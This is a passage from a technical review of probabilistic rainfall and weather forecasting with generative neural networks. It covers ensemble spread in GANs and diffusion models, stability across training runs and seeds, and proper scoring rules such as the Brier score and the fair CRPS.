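With two samples and a true standard deviation of 2, the loss is 1.60 when the samples are identical, 1.30 when their standard deviation is 2, and 1.46 when it is 4. The minimum is at the correct value. This works with absolute error because extra spread raises the error less when the outcome is more uncertain. Spread raises squared error by s²/P, where s is the samples' standard deviation and P is the number of samples, however uncertain the outcome is. A matching reward for variance would therefore cancel the increase and leave the spread undetermined.

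The formula for β assumes that pixels are independent and normally distributed, which is far from true of rain. This is why Bendel and colleagues adjust β during training. A rainfall GAN tuned the same way could still have too much spread in one region and too little in another.

Mao and colleagues use a simpler reward. They generate two images from the same input and maximise

distance between the images ÷ distance between their noise inputs

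This requires no extra network, and it clearly worked on Pix2Pix, where image quality also improved. But the reward has no target, since a larger ratio is always better. The variety depends on the weight of the reward and on how strongly the discriminator counteracts it, so a forecaster would still have to check the spread against observed errors. Hassanaly and colleagues avoid this problem by training the generator towards means and variances they estimated. They report that the generator sampled turbulent wind fields with suitable variety and little loss of quality.

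VARGAN adds a third network that assesses how varied a batch of images is. Mohammadjafari and colleagues train it partly on batches with too little variety, which they make by repeating a few real images. Training such a network for forecasts would be difficult because it also needs examples with enough variety, and the archive holds only one outcome for each set of past conditions.

In *Diverse Image Synthesis from Semantic Layouts via Conditional IMLE*, Li, Zhang and Malik (2018) train an image generator without a discriminator. They argue that GAN training moves each generated image towards some real one, so some real images have no generated image moved towards them and are missing from the output. Their method instead starts from each real image. It generates ten images from the corresponding input, picks the one closest to the real image and trains the model to bring only that one closer.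 The loss does not penalise the other nine for differing from the real image.

But that loss is a best-of-ten score, and such scores can rank a forecast with the wrong probabilities above one with the right ones, as the section on single-run scores showed. So the method should protect against missing outcomes, but it does not guarantee that each outcome appears with the right frequency.

Training on a proper score, such as CRPS, also rewards spread among members, but only as much as the true distribution warrants (see the section on scores for probabilities at one place). The Italian GAN of Camilletti and colleagues, trained mainly on such a score, shows that an adversarially trained model can have adequate spread.

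### GANs, diffusion and flow matching in New Zealand

Rampal and colleagues compared two GANs with two diffusion and three flow-matching models on daily rainfall. Their data came from a regional climate model with a resolution of 12 km. The inputs were wind, temperature and humidity from the same simulations at a resolution of about 130 km, plus the height of the land. All models trained on the same 137 simulated years. To test spread, each model produced ten members for every day of 2097, a year left out of the training data.

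The GAN ResGAN-v1 has a squared-error penalty on individual ensemble members, while ResGAN-v2 has one on the ensemble mean. Both GANs add a random correction to a smooth map from a conventional network and use the same discriminator design.

The team summarised each rank histogram by the standard deviation of its bars, which is 0 for a flat histogram. The table also gives a rough estimate of the share of observations outside the ensemble's range, assuming that all the departure from flatness is split equally between the two outer bars. For a perfect ten-member ensemble, this share would be 18%.

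| Model | Standard deviation of the bars | Approximate share outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| ResGAN-v1 | 0.1330 | 75% |
| ResGAN-v2 | 0.0376 | 34% |
| Three flow-matching models and one diffusion model | 0.0161 or less | 25% or less |

ResGAN-v1's ensemble members were almost identical to one another. ResGAN-v2 was much better but still had too little spread. The remaining diffusion model, which, like the GANs, corrects a smooth map, also had slightly too little spread.

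The improvement from ResGAN-v1 to ResGAN-v2 matches the formulas' prediction, since averaging the members weakens the penalty on spread. But ResGAN-v2 also received the day of the year as an input and had several new network components, some of which were also meant to improve the spread. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the loss. Retraining ResGAN-v2 with the single-member penalty and no other change would isolate the effect of the loss.

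The numerical method that a flow-matching model uses to turn noise into a map also affected spread. In one of the three flow models, a method that uses both the current direction and the direction from the previous step brought the spread–error ratio close to 1 with 25 steps. The simplest method, which uses only the current direction, needed more than 100 steps to reach similar calibration with the same trained network. A team that used too few steps could wrongly blame flow matching itself for the lack of spread.

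Despite its lack of spread, ResGAN-v1 was one of only two models that reliably reproduced how rainfall changed over the simulated century. Its average bias in the projected change in rainfall on each year's wettest day was close to zero, while most of the other models underestimated the change. Rampal and colleagues suggest that the single-member penalty may have helped, but they call their explanations largely speculative. Long-term statistics depend more on variation from day to day than on variation among members for the same day. ResGAN-v1 can therefore be a good choice for climate projections even though it is poorly suited to estimating the chance of heavy rain on a particular day.

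### Noise that persists

Spread also depends on how a model uses its noise over time. Gagne, Christensen and colleagues (2019) tested this with the Lorenz '96 equations in *Machine Learning for Stochastic Parameterization*. Their version has eight slow variables, each linked to 32 fast ones. The forecast model calculates only the slow variables, and a GAN supplies the effect of the missing fast ones at every time step.

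The team tested 20 versions of the GAN, which differed in their inputs and in the size and type of noise. Some versions used white noise, which is drawn afresh at every step, and others used red noise, in which each value is correlated with the one before. The team started 40 forecasts from each of 751 exactly known states, so all the spread came from the GAN's noise.

At a lead time equivalent to about five days in the atmosphere, the GANs with white noise were generally underdispersed, while most of those with red noise were somewhat overdispersed. The GAN with the ratio closest to 1 used red noise. Both types had the same training and differed only in the noise used when making forecasts, so adversarial training alone did not determine the spread.

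Correlated random pushes build up to a larger total over time than independent ones, which partly cancel. Over the 200 steps of such a forecast, independent pushes with a standard deviation of 1 give a total with a standard deviation of about 14. With a correlation of 0.9 between successive pushes, the total has a standard deviation of about 60. The real equations also amplify and damp these pushes, so the figures illustrate only the direction of the effect. The choice between independent and correlated noise doesn't arise in DGMR, because one grid of noise determines all 18 frames of a member.

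The GANs with the most accurate ensemble means did not always have the most reliable spread. Gagne and colleagues also warn that some differences between GANs may have arisen because one happened to converge to a poor solution during training, rather than because of the settings they were comparing.

### Are GANs inherently underdispersed?

Rampal and colleagues found too little spread in their two GANs and conclude that GANs generally produce underdispersed ensembles. The Lorenz experiments and the West African GAN show that this is not always true. Diffusion and flow models can also have far too little spread.

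Guan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *High-Resolution Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator Using Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution*, tested two diffusion models that refine global weather maps from about 300 km to 28 km. They ran the models on coarsened ERA5 maps and on maps from LUCIE, a neural network that imitates the climate. With the LUCIE maps, both models had a spread–error ratio of 0.229 for the east–west wind, and one had a ratio of only 0.108 for temperature.

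StormDiT, a rectified-flow model for radar nowcasts, is at the other end of the range. In *StormDiT*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the model on the 200 most intense events in the test set of SEVIR, a public collection of American storm data. Its average ratio was 0.96. DiffCast, a diffusion model, had a ratio above 1.05 on the same events.

| Model | Forecast quantity | Members | Spread–error ratio |
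|---|---|---|---|
| GAN of Sagna and colleagues | Daily rain, single pixels | 10 | 0.92 |
| The same GAN | Daily rain, averages over 2° boxes | 10 | 0.76 |
| Conditional diffusion model of Guan and colleagues | East–west wind, ERA5 input | 16 | 0.65 |
| The same diffusion model | East–west wind, LUCIE input | 16 | 0.23 |
| The same diffusion model | Rain, ERA5 input | 16 | 0.24 |
| StormDiT | Water content of intense storms | 15 | 0.96 |

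These figures show that neither family has a fixed ratio, but they can't be used to rank the families. The lowest wind ratio is particularly hard to interpret. All members for a given time share the same LUCIE map, so errors in that map add to the forecast error without adding to the spread. The tests with LUCIE and ERA5 input may also have differed. LUCIE produces its own sequence of weather, which can't match the real weather day by day over several years. Yet the conditional model's CRPS for the north–south wind was much better with LUCIE maps (0.47 metres per second) than with ERA5 maps (1.55). This suggests that the LUCIE scores describe long-term averages, not individual maps. The ratios of 0.56 to 0.66 for temperature and wind with ERA5 input are therefore better evidence that this diffusion model was underdispersed.

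The other diffusion model learns what detailed weather maps look like in general, and is steered towards the coarse input only when it makes a map. The strength of this steering is a setting, and raising it makes the ensemble members more alike. Guan and colleagues did not search systematically for the best setting, so they attribute the narrow ensemble to the configuration they used.

StormDiT's ratio needs adjusting in the other direction. If Sun and colleagues did not correct for ensemble size, a perfect ensemble of 15 would score about 0.97 or 0.94, depending on how they calculated the variance. They also chose events by peak intensity. If the peak came during the forecast period, this would favour cases where even a perfect model would forecast too little rain, which would lower the ratio. StormDiT may therefore have slightly too much spread over all events, even though its ratio is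 below 1 on the selected ones. AlignPre, a flow-matching model, had a ratio of only 0.60 on American radar data before Yu and colleagues tuned it for hits.

GANs are still likely to have more trouble with spread, because their usual error penalties act on finished forecasts and favour members that agree. Diffusion training also minimises a squared error, but it is the error in predicting the noise added to a map. A perfectly trained diffusion model, run with enough steps, would produce members with the correct spread. The New Zealand results fit this explanation, since the two GANs had the penalties on finished forecasts and the diffusion and flow models did not.

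A fair test would give every model the same training data, inputs, events and number of members, and apply the same correction for ensemble size. It would compare spread with error both at single pixels and over large areas, because the West African GAN looks much better at single pixels than over large areas. It would also include a GAN with a remedy for mode collapse, and diffusion and flow models with enough steps. The New Zealand study meets the requirements for data and ensemble size, but its GANs had no explicit reward for spread.

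Each model would also need several training runs. Sagna and colleagues trained their GAN only once, so its ratio of 0.92 could be partly due to luck.

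## Stability across seeds, retraining and inputs

A generative forecast might not be repeatable for several reasons, including luck in a single training run. Researchers use "stable" in at least five senses, and a model can be stable in one sense but not another.

| What changes | Variation that is wanted | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The noise | Members differ, but their distribution stays the same | Probabilities that jump from one ensemble to the next, or members that never differ |
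| The training run or checkpoint | As little as possible in probabilities, spread and scores | Conclusions that depend on which training the team happened to use |
| The input, by a small amount | A response about as large as the real weather's | A big change after a tiny measurement error, or no response at all |
| The time of issue | Revisions that follow new observations | Forecasts of the same event that swing back and forth |
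| The lead time, within one member | Rain that moves, grows and decays at the observed pace | Flicker, frozen rain or slow drift |

### New noise and the size of the ensemble

Suppose a model gives heavy rain over a town a probability p, and a forecaster estimates it by counting K independent members. The standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/K)

For a probability of 0.1, the standard error is 0.067 with 20 members and 0.009 with 1,000. The table gives standard errors in percentage points and the chance that no member shows the event.

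| Members | Standard error at 10% | No member shows it | Standard error at 1% | No member shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | 12% | 2.2 | 82% |
| 50 | 4.2 | 0.5% | 1.4 | 61% |
| 200 | 2.1 | under 0.1% | 0.7 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | under 0.1% | 0.3 | under 0.1% |

To choose an ensemble size, a forecaster can decide on an acceptable standard error e and solve for K:

K = p(1 − p)/e²

Estimating a probability of 10% with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 225 ensemble members. Rare events need many more, because a standard error of 2 points is too large to be useful when the probability is 1%. Estimating a probability of 1% with a standard error of 0.2 points takes about 2,500 members.

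The acceptable error depends on the decision. The flood office in the section on calibration should act whenever the probability exceeds 20%. If the model's probability is 30%, a 20-member ensemble will show 20% or less in 24% of cases, and the office will wrongly do nothing. With 100 members, this happens in under 2% of cases.

The formula also gives the expected difference between two ensembles with different seeds (the starting values for the random numbers). Two estimates of a 10% probability from 20 members each should typically differ by about 9 points. A much larger difference suggests that the members within an ensemble are not independent, perhaps because of a programming error. Perfect agreement on every event is also a bad sign, because a generator whose output doesn't depend on the random numbers gives every event a probability of 0 or 100%, and the same one with every seed.

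More members bring the estimate closer to the model's own probability, which may be wrong. If that probability is q and the true one is p, the expected squared error is

(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/K

If the true probability of an event is 20% and the model's probability is 10%, the typical error is 12.0 percentage points with 20 members and 10.0 with 1,000. More seeds cannot reduce the error below 10 points, because every seed samples the same wrong distribution.

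Saving the seed may not be enough to recreate a member exactly. Physics-based models normally give the same output to the last bit when rerun. *AICON* (2026), which describes the German weather service's global machine-learning model, reports that the service gave up this exact reproducibility because the benefits didn't justify the extra computation. Reruns can differ for reasons that include non-deterministic algorithms and the way processors divide the work. A service that may later have to justify a warning should therefore store the members it used.

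### A repeatable score from a narrow ensemble

*Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* shows that an ensemble with too little spread can still have stable scores. Its flow-matching model forecasts 100 minutes of American radar maps. When the developers repeated the evaluation with three sampling seeds, the main hit score, the CSI averaged over several thresholds, had a standard deviation of 0.00006, and the scores for heavy rain varied by about 0.0002. Yet the ensemble's spread was only about 0.43 of its error, and its rank histogram was U-shaped.

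The score varied little because the evaluation averaged out the noise twice. First, it combined 16 members into each scored map using a *probability-matched mean*, which keeps the spatial pattern of the ensemble mean but replaces its values, in order of size, with values from the members. This restores the heavy rain that plain averaging removes. The evaluation then averaged the score over 8,096 test sequences, which shrinks independent random variation by a factor of 90. Almost any model would have a repeatable score under these conditions, and a collapsed GAN that ignored its random input would have a standard deviation of exactly zero.

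The developers also varied the ensemble size, and those results do show that the spread is too small. The mean squared error was 366.8 with one member, 315.7 with 16 and 312.7 with 64. According to the section on single-run scores, the error of a K-member mean is a fixed part plus s²/K, where s² is the members' variance. A fixed part of about 312 and a variance of about 55 fit the published errors well. The implied ratio of spread to error is √(55/312), or 0.42, almost the same as the published 0.43. The agreement is partly coincidental, since the formula applies to a plain mean, not a probability-matched one. Still, a single draw from the true distribution should have twice the mean squared error of a very large ensemble's mean, and here a single member had only 18% more.

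The developers call the variation between seeds negligible compared with their margins over other models. That is right for sampling noise, but they trained each model only once. In one experiment, they gave the network either a physics-based motion forecast or another neural network's forecast as additional input. The hit scores were 0.3601 and 0.3571, respectively. The difference is 50 times the standard deviation between sampling seeds, but two trainings of the same version might also differ by 0.003. Only retraining could show whether they do. A run on the smaller French data set took about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor, so a few repeats would probably have been feasible.

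### Retraining

A network's initial weights, the order of its training examples and the noise used in training are usually random. *Further analysis of cGAN* (2023) shows how much this randomness can matter. It used a conditional GAN to turn coarse ERA5 data into detailed rain maps for three regions of the United States and for the United Kingdom. The researchers trained a separate GAN for each region, then trained each again from scratch and tested both versions on the same dates.

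The spectrum error in the table is the root-mean-square difference, in decibels, between the power spectra of the generated and observed maps. Lower values are better for both scores.

| Region | CRPS, first and second training | Spectrum error, first and second training |
|---|---|---|
| Portland | 0.068, 0.064 | 1.6, 2.1 |
| Sioux City | 0.059, 0.062 | 6.9, 1.8 |
| Washington DC | 0.112, 0.112 | 1.4, 3.2 |
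| United Kingdom | 0.096, 0.094 | 1.5, 1.0 |

After retraining, the CRPS barely changed, but the spectrum error more than doubled for Washington and fell by almost three quarters for Sioux City. The choice of test dates does not explain this. The error for Sioux City was 5.7 on one half of the dates and 8.0 on the other after the first training, and 1.6 and 2.1 after the second.

Using the second Sioux City training would have reversed one of the study's comparisons. In the first round of training, the GANs trained on Portland and Washington data reproduced the spectrum in Sioux City better than the local GAN did, with errors of 5.5 and 3.5 against 6.9. After the second training, the local GAN's error was 1.8, lower than both.

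Two trainings are too few to estimate the variation in any one region. Pooling the four pairs gives a rough standard deviation between trainings of 0.002 for CRPS and 1.9 decibels for the spectrum error, although Sioux City contributes most of the second figure. Comparing two designs with n trainings each has a standard error of

(standard deviation between trainings) × √(2/n)

Detecting a CRPS difference of 0.002 at two standard errors would therefore take about eight trainings of each design. Each training took the team that first built this GAN about three days on one graphics processor, so the 16 trainings would take about 48 days. The researchers who retrained it say that more than two trainings per region would have required too much computing.

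Ravuri and colleagues trained DGMR six times, each time with a different sequence of examples, and plotted the variation in CSI, CRPS and the rank histogram. For comparison, they also trained a conventional network six times and ran PySTEPS six times. They describe the error bars as one standard deviation in the text but as 95% confidence intervals in the captions. With six trainings, the two are nearly the same width if the interval is for the average score.

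They also tested whether the difference between two models could be due to the particular weather in the test year. They treated every other week as one independent case, which gave 26 cases, and repeatedly swapped the two models' scores at random within weeks. This test does not measure the effect of retraining, because it compares only two networks that were already trained. Comparing designs convincingly requires training each one several times and testing on enough independent weather.

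Many results, including those of the West African GAN, come from a single training run. Sagna and colleagues did compare versions of its smooth-map network over five training runs, but each run took only about 16 minutes. A single training run can show that a particular trained network works, but it is weaker evidence that the design works or that it beats a rival by a small margin.

### Choosing a checkpoint

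A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved during training. When a network minimises a fixed error, developers can usually stop training once the error on separate validation data no longer falls. A GAN has no such simple signal, because the generator's loss depends on a discriminator that is also changing.

The CRPS and spectrum error of the UK version of the GAN described above fluctuated strongly between checkpoints and did not improve steadily during training. Its developers saved 100 checkpoints and scored the last third on weather from 2019. Among those with the best CRPS, they picked one by inspecting the rank histograms, including separate ones for heavy rain. They then tested it on weather from 2020. The chosen generator had been trained on 460,800 of the 640,000 samples, so the last checkpoint was not the best.

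The separate test year matters because the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. If 34 checkpoints were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard deviations better than the average, and this advantage would disappear on new data. To measure how much results vary between trainings, a team should repeat the checkpoint selection for each training.

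The choice of checkpoint can also affect spread. *Stochastic Super-Resolution for Downscaling Time-Evolving Atmospheric Fields with a Generative Adversarial Network* (2020) tracked both single-image quality and the ranks of the true values among 100 members. The rank measures improved quickly at first, then kept improving slowly for much longer than image quality, until the generator had seen at least 300,000 sequences. Stopping when the images looked good would have produced a worse ensemble. For generators with too little training, changing the strength of the noise could significantly improve the rank measures. This correction is easy, but a team should tune it on validation data because it changes the spread without improving what the network has learned about the weather.

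### Small changes in the input

Radar maps contain errors, so a forecast should not depend heavily on details smaller than those errors. To test this, a team can add errors δ of realistic size to the past maps x, run the generator G again with the same noise z, and compare G(z; x) with G(z; x + δ). If the noise also changed, it would mask the effect of the added errors.

Small differences in the input should grow somewhat in the forecast, because they also grow in the real atmosphere. A model whose output never responded to them would therefore be wrong too, at least at long lead times. A large change in the first few minutes would be more suspicious, as would a jump in the probability of heavy rain from 35% to 60% after a change of 0.1 mm per hour in the radar maps.

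*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) proposes a related test for automated decisions in general. The test adds small random noise to an input and examines a group of models that perform almost equally well. A case counts as consistent if the models' average prediction is well clear of the decision threshold after allowing for the variation the noise causes. The same idea would suit flood warnings. If the warning threshold is 20% and the forecast is 22%, but errors as large as the radar's move the forecast between 15% and 30%, the decision depends on details that the radar cannot measure.

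A team should be careful about adding measurement errors to the input of operational forecasts, because this could count the same uncertainty twice. A nowcasting GAN learns from radar maps that already contain such errors, so its ensemble members should already reflect the resulting uncertainty.

### Successive forecasts of the same event

If DGMR runs every five minutes, it can make 18 forecasts of the rain at 17:45, the first using radar maps up to 16:15 and the last using maps up to 17:40. Users notice when these forecasts contradict each other. *AICON* checks the German model for such contradictions with two measures, jumpiness and the flip-flop index.

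A common version of the flip-flop index for n successive forecasts is

[sum of the absolute changes − (highest forecast − lowest forecast)] / (n − 2)

Forecasts of 4, 5, 8 and 9 mm change by 5 mm in total and have a range of 5 mm, so their index is 0. Forecasts of 4, 8, 5 and 9 mm have the same range but reverse direction twice, so they change by 11 mm in total and their index is 3 mm.

A model that always forecasts the long-run average would score a perfect 0, so a low index is not evidence of accuracy. Forecasts should change when new observations arrive, but the direction of the next change should be unpredictable, because a forecaster who expects the probability to rise at the next update should raise it now.

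Suppose a probability forecast starts at p, always makes the best use of the information so far, and ends at 0 or 1 once the outcome is known. Its squared revisions then add up to p(1 − p) on average, however many updates there are. For forecasts that start at 0.3, the total should average 0.21. If the average over many such events is much higher, the forecasts change too much or were overconfident along the way. If it is lower, the starting probabilities were probably miscalibrated, or the model responds too slowly to new information.

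Ensemble size also matters here. For a probability near 0.3, drawing new noise for each ensemble of 20 members makes successive estimates typically differ by about 0.14, even without new information about the weather. Ten such updates would add about 0.21 to the total, which doubles it. With 1,000 members, the typical difference is 0.02. Reusing the same random numbers at each update may make the sequence look steadier, but each estimate still has the sampling error of a small ensemble. Showing users one member per update would be worse, since most of the change between two members comes from the noise.

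### Evolution over lead time

A member should also change at a realistic pace from one map to the next. *Beyond Resolution* (2026), a study of hourly regional climate downscaling with 12 members, measures this by lagged autocorrelation, the correlation between the values at a grid cell and the values at the same cell a fixed number of hours later, averaged over the region. The target is the autocorrelation of the reference data rather than the smoothest possible sequence, in which the weather would never change.

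Drawing fresh noise for every hour can make the sequence unrealistic without making any single map worse. Suppose the coarse input determines half of the variance in hourly rain and the noise supplies the other half. In the real rain, the half determined by the input has a correlation of 0.9 from one hour to the next and the other half 0.7, so the total has a correlation of 0.8. With independent noise each hour, the generated rain has a correlation of only 0.45, so showers appear and disappear too abruptly.

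The flicker also affects the forecast of total rainfall. Suppose the unknown part has a standard deviation of 1 mm in each hour and its correlation fades steadily (0.7 after one hour, 0.49 after two and so on). Its six-hour total then has a standard deviation of 4.5 mm. If an ensemble draws independent noise each hour, its total has a standard deviation of only 2.4 mm. Its spread would be right in every hour but about half what it should be for the six-hour total, which is often what matters for floods. DGMR uses a single grid of noise per member instead of drawing new noise at each step, but this does not guarantee the correct correlation.

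Models that feed their own output back in can also drift. *Sonny-ENS* (2026), which describes a global machine-learning ensemble, reports a drift in the tropics after training with CRPS. Training the model over several steps of its own forecasts removed the drift. But when the German service trained a coarse version of its model this way, on 24-hour sequences, the forecasts lost detail at scales below 1,000 km, and the service left this step out of the final model. The service used squared error as its loss, which favours smooth forecasts when the future is uncertain, so a loss that scores the whole ensemble may preserve more detail.

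### Splitting the variance

A single ensemble cannot show how much of its variation comes from the noise, the input or randomness in training, but a planned experiment can separate these sources. Kühbacher and colleagues did this for noise and input in the Lorenz '96 equations, where they could make as many forecasts as they wanted.

To get the 400 forecasts for each of their 300 original states, they made 20 slightly different starting states by adding random errors, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of the system's normal variability. They then ran each of these 20 times with different noise. They split the variance within each set of 400 as follows:

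total = input part + noise part + interaction

The input part is the variance of the 20 averages found by averaging the 20 noise runs for each starting state. The noise part is the same calculation with the roles reversed. The interaction is the remaining variance, which arises when the effect of a noise draw depends on the starting state. The parts would be impossible to separate if every forecast had its own starting error and its own noise, as in many operational ensembles.

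The early growth of spread depended on whether the noise persisted between steps. In most of the models based on normalizing flows (a type of generative network) that drew fresh noise at each step, the starting errors controlled this growth. In two models with persistent noise, the noise dominated instead, and the total spread grew fastest. Adding noise made the spread reach its final level sooner but did not raise that level.

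In the models with noise, the interaction soon became the largest part of the variance. Kühbacher and colleagues attribute this to the way the equations link the two sources, but at long lead times the formulas give a large interaction whatever started the divergence. Once chaos has made the 400 forecasts effectively independent, the average of any 20 has one twentieth of the total variance, so the split is 5% input, 5% noise and 90% interaction. It is therefore most informative early in the forecast.

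One of their models is close to a test of retraining. It added no noise during the forecast, but each run used a different plausible set of coefficients for the same fitted curve. These differences had almost no effect on the forecasts until about three time units, or 15 days in the atmosphere, because there was enough data to estimate the coefficients precisely. Neural networks may vary much more, since training twice on the same data can produce quite different solutions, as it did with the Sioux City GANs.

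For a GAN, the experiment needs training as a third factor. A team would train the generator several times, give every version the same set of perturbed inputs, and draw many noise samples for each pair of version and input. The same noise sample has unrelated effects in two separately trained generators, so the comparison between trainings should use averages over many draws.

For example, two trainings and two versions of the radar input might give these average rain rates for one event, in mm per hour:

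| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Training B | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Suppose the noise has a variance of 16 within each of the four combinations. The averages for the two trainings, 5 and 9, have a variance of 4, and so do those for the two inputs. The averages for the four combinations have a variance of 9 around the overall mean of 7. Subtracting 4 for training and 4 for the input leaves 1 for the interaction. The total variance is 25, of which noise accounts for 64%, training 16%, the input 16% and the interaction 4%.

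The noise part should reflect real uncertainty about the weather, and a team can check it against forecast errors over many events. The training part shows that the forecast depends on which network the team happened to keep. With only 20 draws per combination, each average would have a sampling variance of 16/20, or 0.8, so the team should subtract the effect of chance before attributing differences to training. It should also compare the spread and event probabilities from one training to the next, because two generators can have the same mean but very different spreads.

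Retraining takes nearly all the computing time in such an experiment. Five training runs, ten inputs and 20 noise draws give 1,000 forecasts per event, which would take about 21 minutes to generate on one graphics processor at DGMR's speed.

A team that has trained a model several times can also combine the trained models into one ensemble. *Sonny-ENS* has 51 members, 17 from each of three trained models, and uses dropout to vary the members within each model. In the example above, pooling the forecasts from the two trainings for a given input would add the difference between them to the spread. This is reasonable because that difference reflects real uncertainty about the right forecast. But the pooled ensemble's spread still needs to be tested against its error, because the differences between trainings may not match the errors they share.

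## Scores for probabilities at one place

A *scoring rule* gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known, and the average over many events can be used to rank several versions of a model. Spread–error ratios, rank histograms and reliability diagrams don't give an overall ranking, because each tests only one quality, and a model can be better on one and worse on another. However, some scoring rules give better average scores to forecasters who issue the wrong probabilities.

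### Proper scores

Suppose the chance of heavy rain is 30%, and a forecast is scored by the absolute difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if heavy rain falls and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.7 when heavy rain falls and 0.3 when it doesn't, which averages 0.42. A forecast of 0% averages 0.30, so a forecaster gets the best average score by forecasting 0% instead of the true 30%.

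A score is *proper* if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, whatever that distribution is. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The *Brier score* squares the difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y:

Brier score = (p − y)²

If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first part, and the second is zero only when p = q. In the example, the 30% forecast now has an average score of 0.21, and the 0% forecast has an average score of 0.30.

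Proper scores reward both calibration and sharpness, as the July example from the section on calibration shows. Rain exceeds 5 mm per hour in 3% of hours, all of them among the 10% that look risky on the radar.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 3% in every hour | 0.0291 |
| 30% in risky hours, 0% in the rest | 0.0210 |
| 50% in risky hours, 0% in the rest | 0.0250 |
| 100% in risky hours, 0% in the rest | 0.0700 |

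The first two forecasts are calibrated, and the sharper one has the better score. The third is overconfident but still scores better than the constant 3%, because identifying the risky hours improves its score more than the error in the probability worsens it. The last forecast is the sharpest and has by far the worst score.

The general theory comes from Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper on strictly proper scoring rules. For yes-or-no events, they showed that a score is proper exactly when it has the form

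G(p) + (y − p) · G′(p)

where G is a concave function (one that curves downwards) and G′ is its slope. For the Brier score, G(p) = p(1 − p). G(p) is also the expected score of a calibrated forecast of p, which explains the reward for sharpness. Replacing a constant 3% with a calibrated mixture of 30% and 0% replaces G(0.03) with an average of G(0.3) and G(0), and for a concave function that average can't be higher.

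### The CRPS

The Brier score judges one threshold at a time. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds, so it judges the whole forecast distribution of one quantity, such as the rain rate at one place. For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_K and an observation y, the sum works out as

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ · average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first average is of the distances from the members to the observation. The second is of the distances between members, over all K² ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. Without the second term, the best ensemble would have every member at the median.

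Suppose four members forecast 0, 2, 4 and 6 mm per hour and the observation is 3. Their distances to the observation are 3, 1, 1 and 3, which average 2. The distances over the 16 ordered pairs of members add up to 40, so their average is 2.5 and half of that is 1.25. The CRPS is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 mm per hour.

For a single forecast, or a collapsed ensemble with identical members, the distance between members is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. The CRPS can therefore compare an ensemble with a network that gives one map per event, since both scores are in the same units. The comparison doesn't require choosing a member or averaging the maps, which avoids several of the problems described in the section on single-run scores.

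### The fair estimate

The CRPS is proper for a forecast distribution, but a generative model gives only a few draws from one. Treating those draws as the whole distribution makes the score worse by an amount that depends on the spread. The *fair* CRPS corrects for this by dividing the sum of the distances between members by K(K − 1) instead of K², so that pairs of a member with itself aren't counted. In the example, the average distance becomes 40/12 = 3.33, and the fair CRPS is 2 − 3.33/2 = 0.33.

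The two estimates are related by

ordinary CRPS = fair CRPS + d/(2K)

where d is the average distance between different members. The extra term penalises spread, much like the s²/K term that an error penalty adds to a GAN's training loss.

The statistician Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014), calculated the effect of this penalty when the truth and the members follow bell curves with the same mean. If the correct spread is 1, the ordinary CRPS is lowest at a spread of 0.38 for two members, 0.63 for four and 0.79 for eight. Minimising the expected score gives a general formula for the favoured spread:

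(K − 1) / √(K² + 2K − 1)

For ten members this is 0.83. The table gives expected scores calculated from the same bell curves.

| Members | Spread with the best ordinary CRPS | Ordinary CRPS at that spread | Ordinary CRPS at the correct spread | Fair CRPS at the correct spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.746 | 0.846 | 0.564 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.676 | 0.705 | 0.564 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 0.564 |
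| 50 | 0.96 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.564 |

A fully collapsed ensemble has an expected CRPS of 0.798 at any size. With two members, the ordinary estimate gives a collapsed model a better score than a perfect one. With ten, having too little spread improves the score by less than 1%, which matters only when models' scores are close. The fair estimate is always lowest at the correct spread.

Fair scores are useful only as averages over many events, because they can look odd for a single event. With two members, the fair CRPS is zero whenever the observation lies between them, so members of 0 and 40 mm per hour get a perfect score for an observation of 3 mm per hour. Such wide forecasts don't get the best scores on average, because they score badly whenever the observation falls outside the range.

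No useful fair score exists for a single-member ensemble. Ferro gives the example of an event with a 25% chance. A single random draw from the true distribution has an average Brier score of 0.375, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast that never shows the event, and no correction for ensemble size can fix this.

### Comparing ensembles of different sizes

A perfect model with K ensemble members has an expected ordinary CRPS (K + 1)/K times that of an infinite ensemble. The factor is the same for squared error, so larger ensembles have the same unfair advantage under both scores.

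To compare the models themselves, a tester should use the fair CRPS for both. Another option is to convert both scores to a common ensemble size M, as Ferro (2017), in *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, recommends. The expected score with M members is

fair CRPS + d/(2M)

For the four members in the example, the conversion gives 0.37 for an ensemble of 50. It also lets a forecaster estimate how much a larger ensemble would help before running one.

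The ordinary CRPS, unlike the fair version, measures how good the probabilities are for someone who counts the members actually issued. A flood office that receives four members, for example, can't use the distribution they came from. *Ensemble forecasts*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, gives this reason for using the ordinary version by default. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) recommends the correction when ensembles differ in size or when the underlying distribution is of interest. The underlying distribution is usually of interest in research papers that compare generative models, so they should report the fair version, or at least state the estimator and the number of members.

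The correction also assumes the members are independent draws. This holds for a GAN that uses new noise for each member, but not for an ensemble that pools several trained networks, because members from the same network tend to be more alike than members from different networks. Ferro shows that no single score is fair for every form of dependence, and suggests treating the members as independent if users will do so anyway.

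### Training on the score

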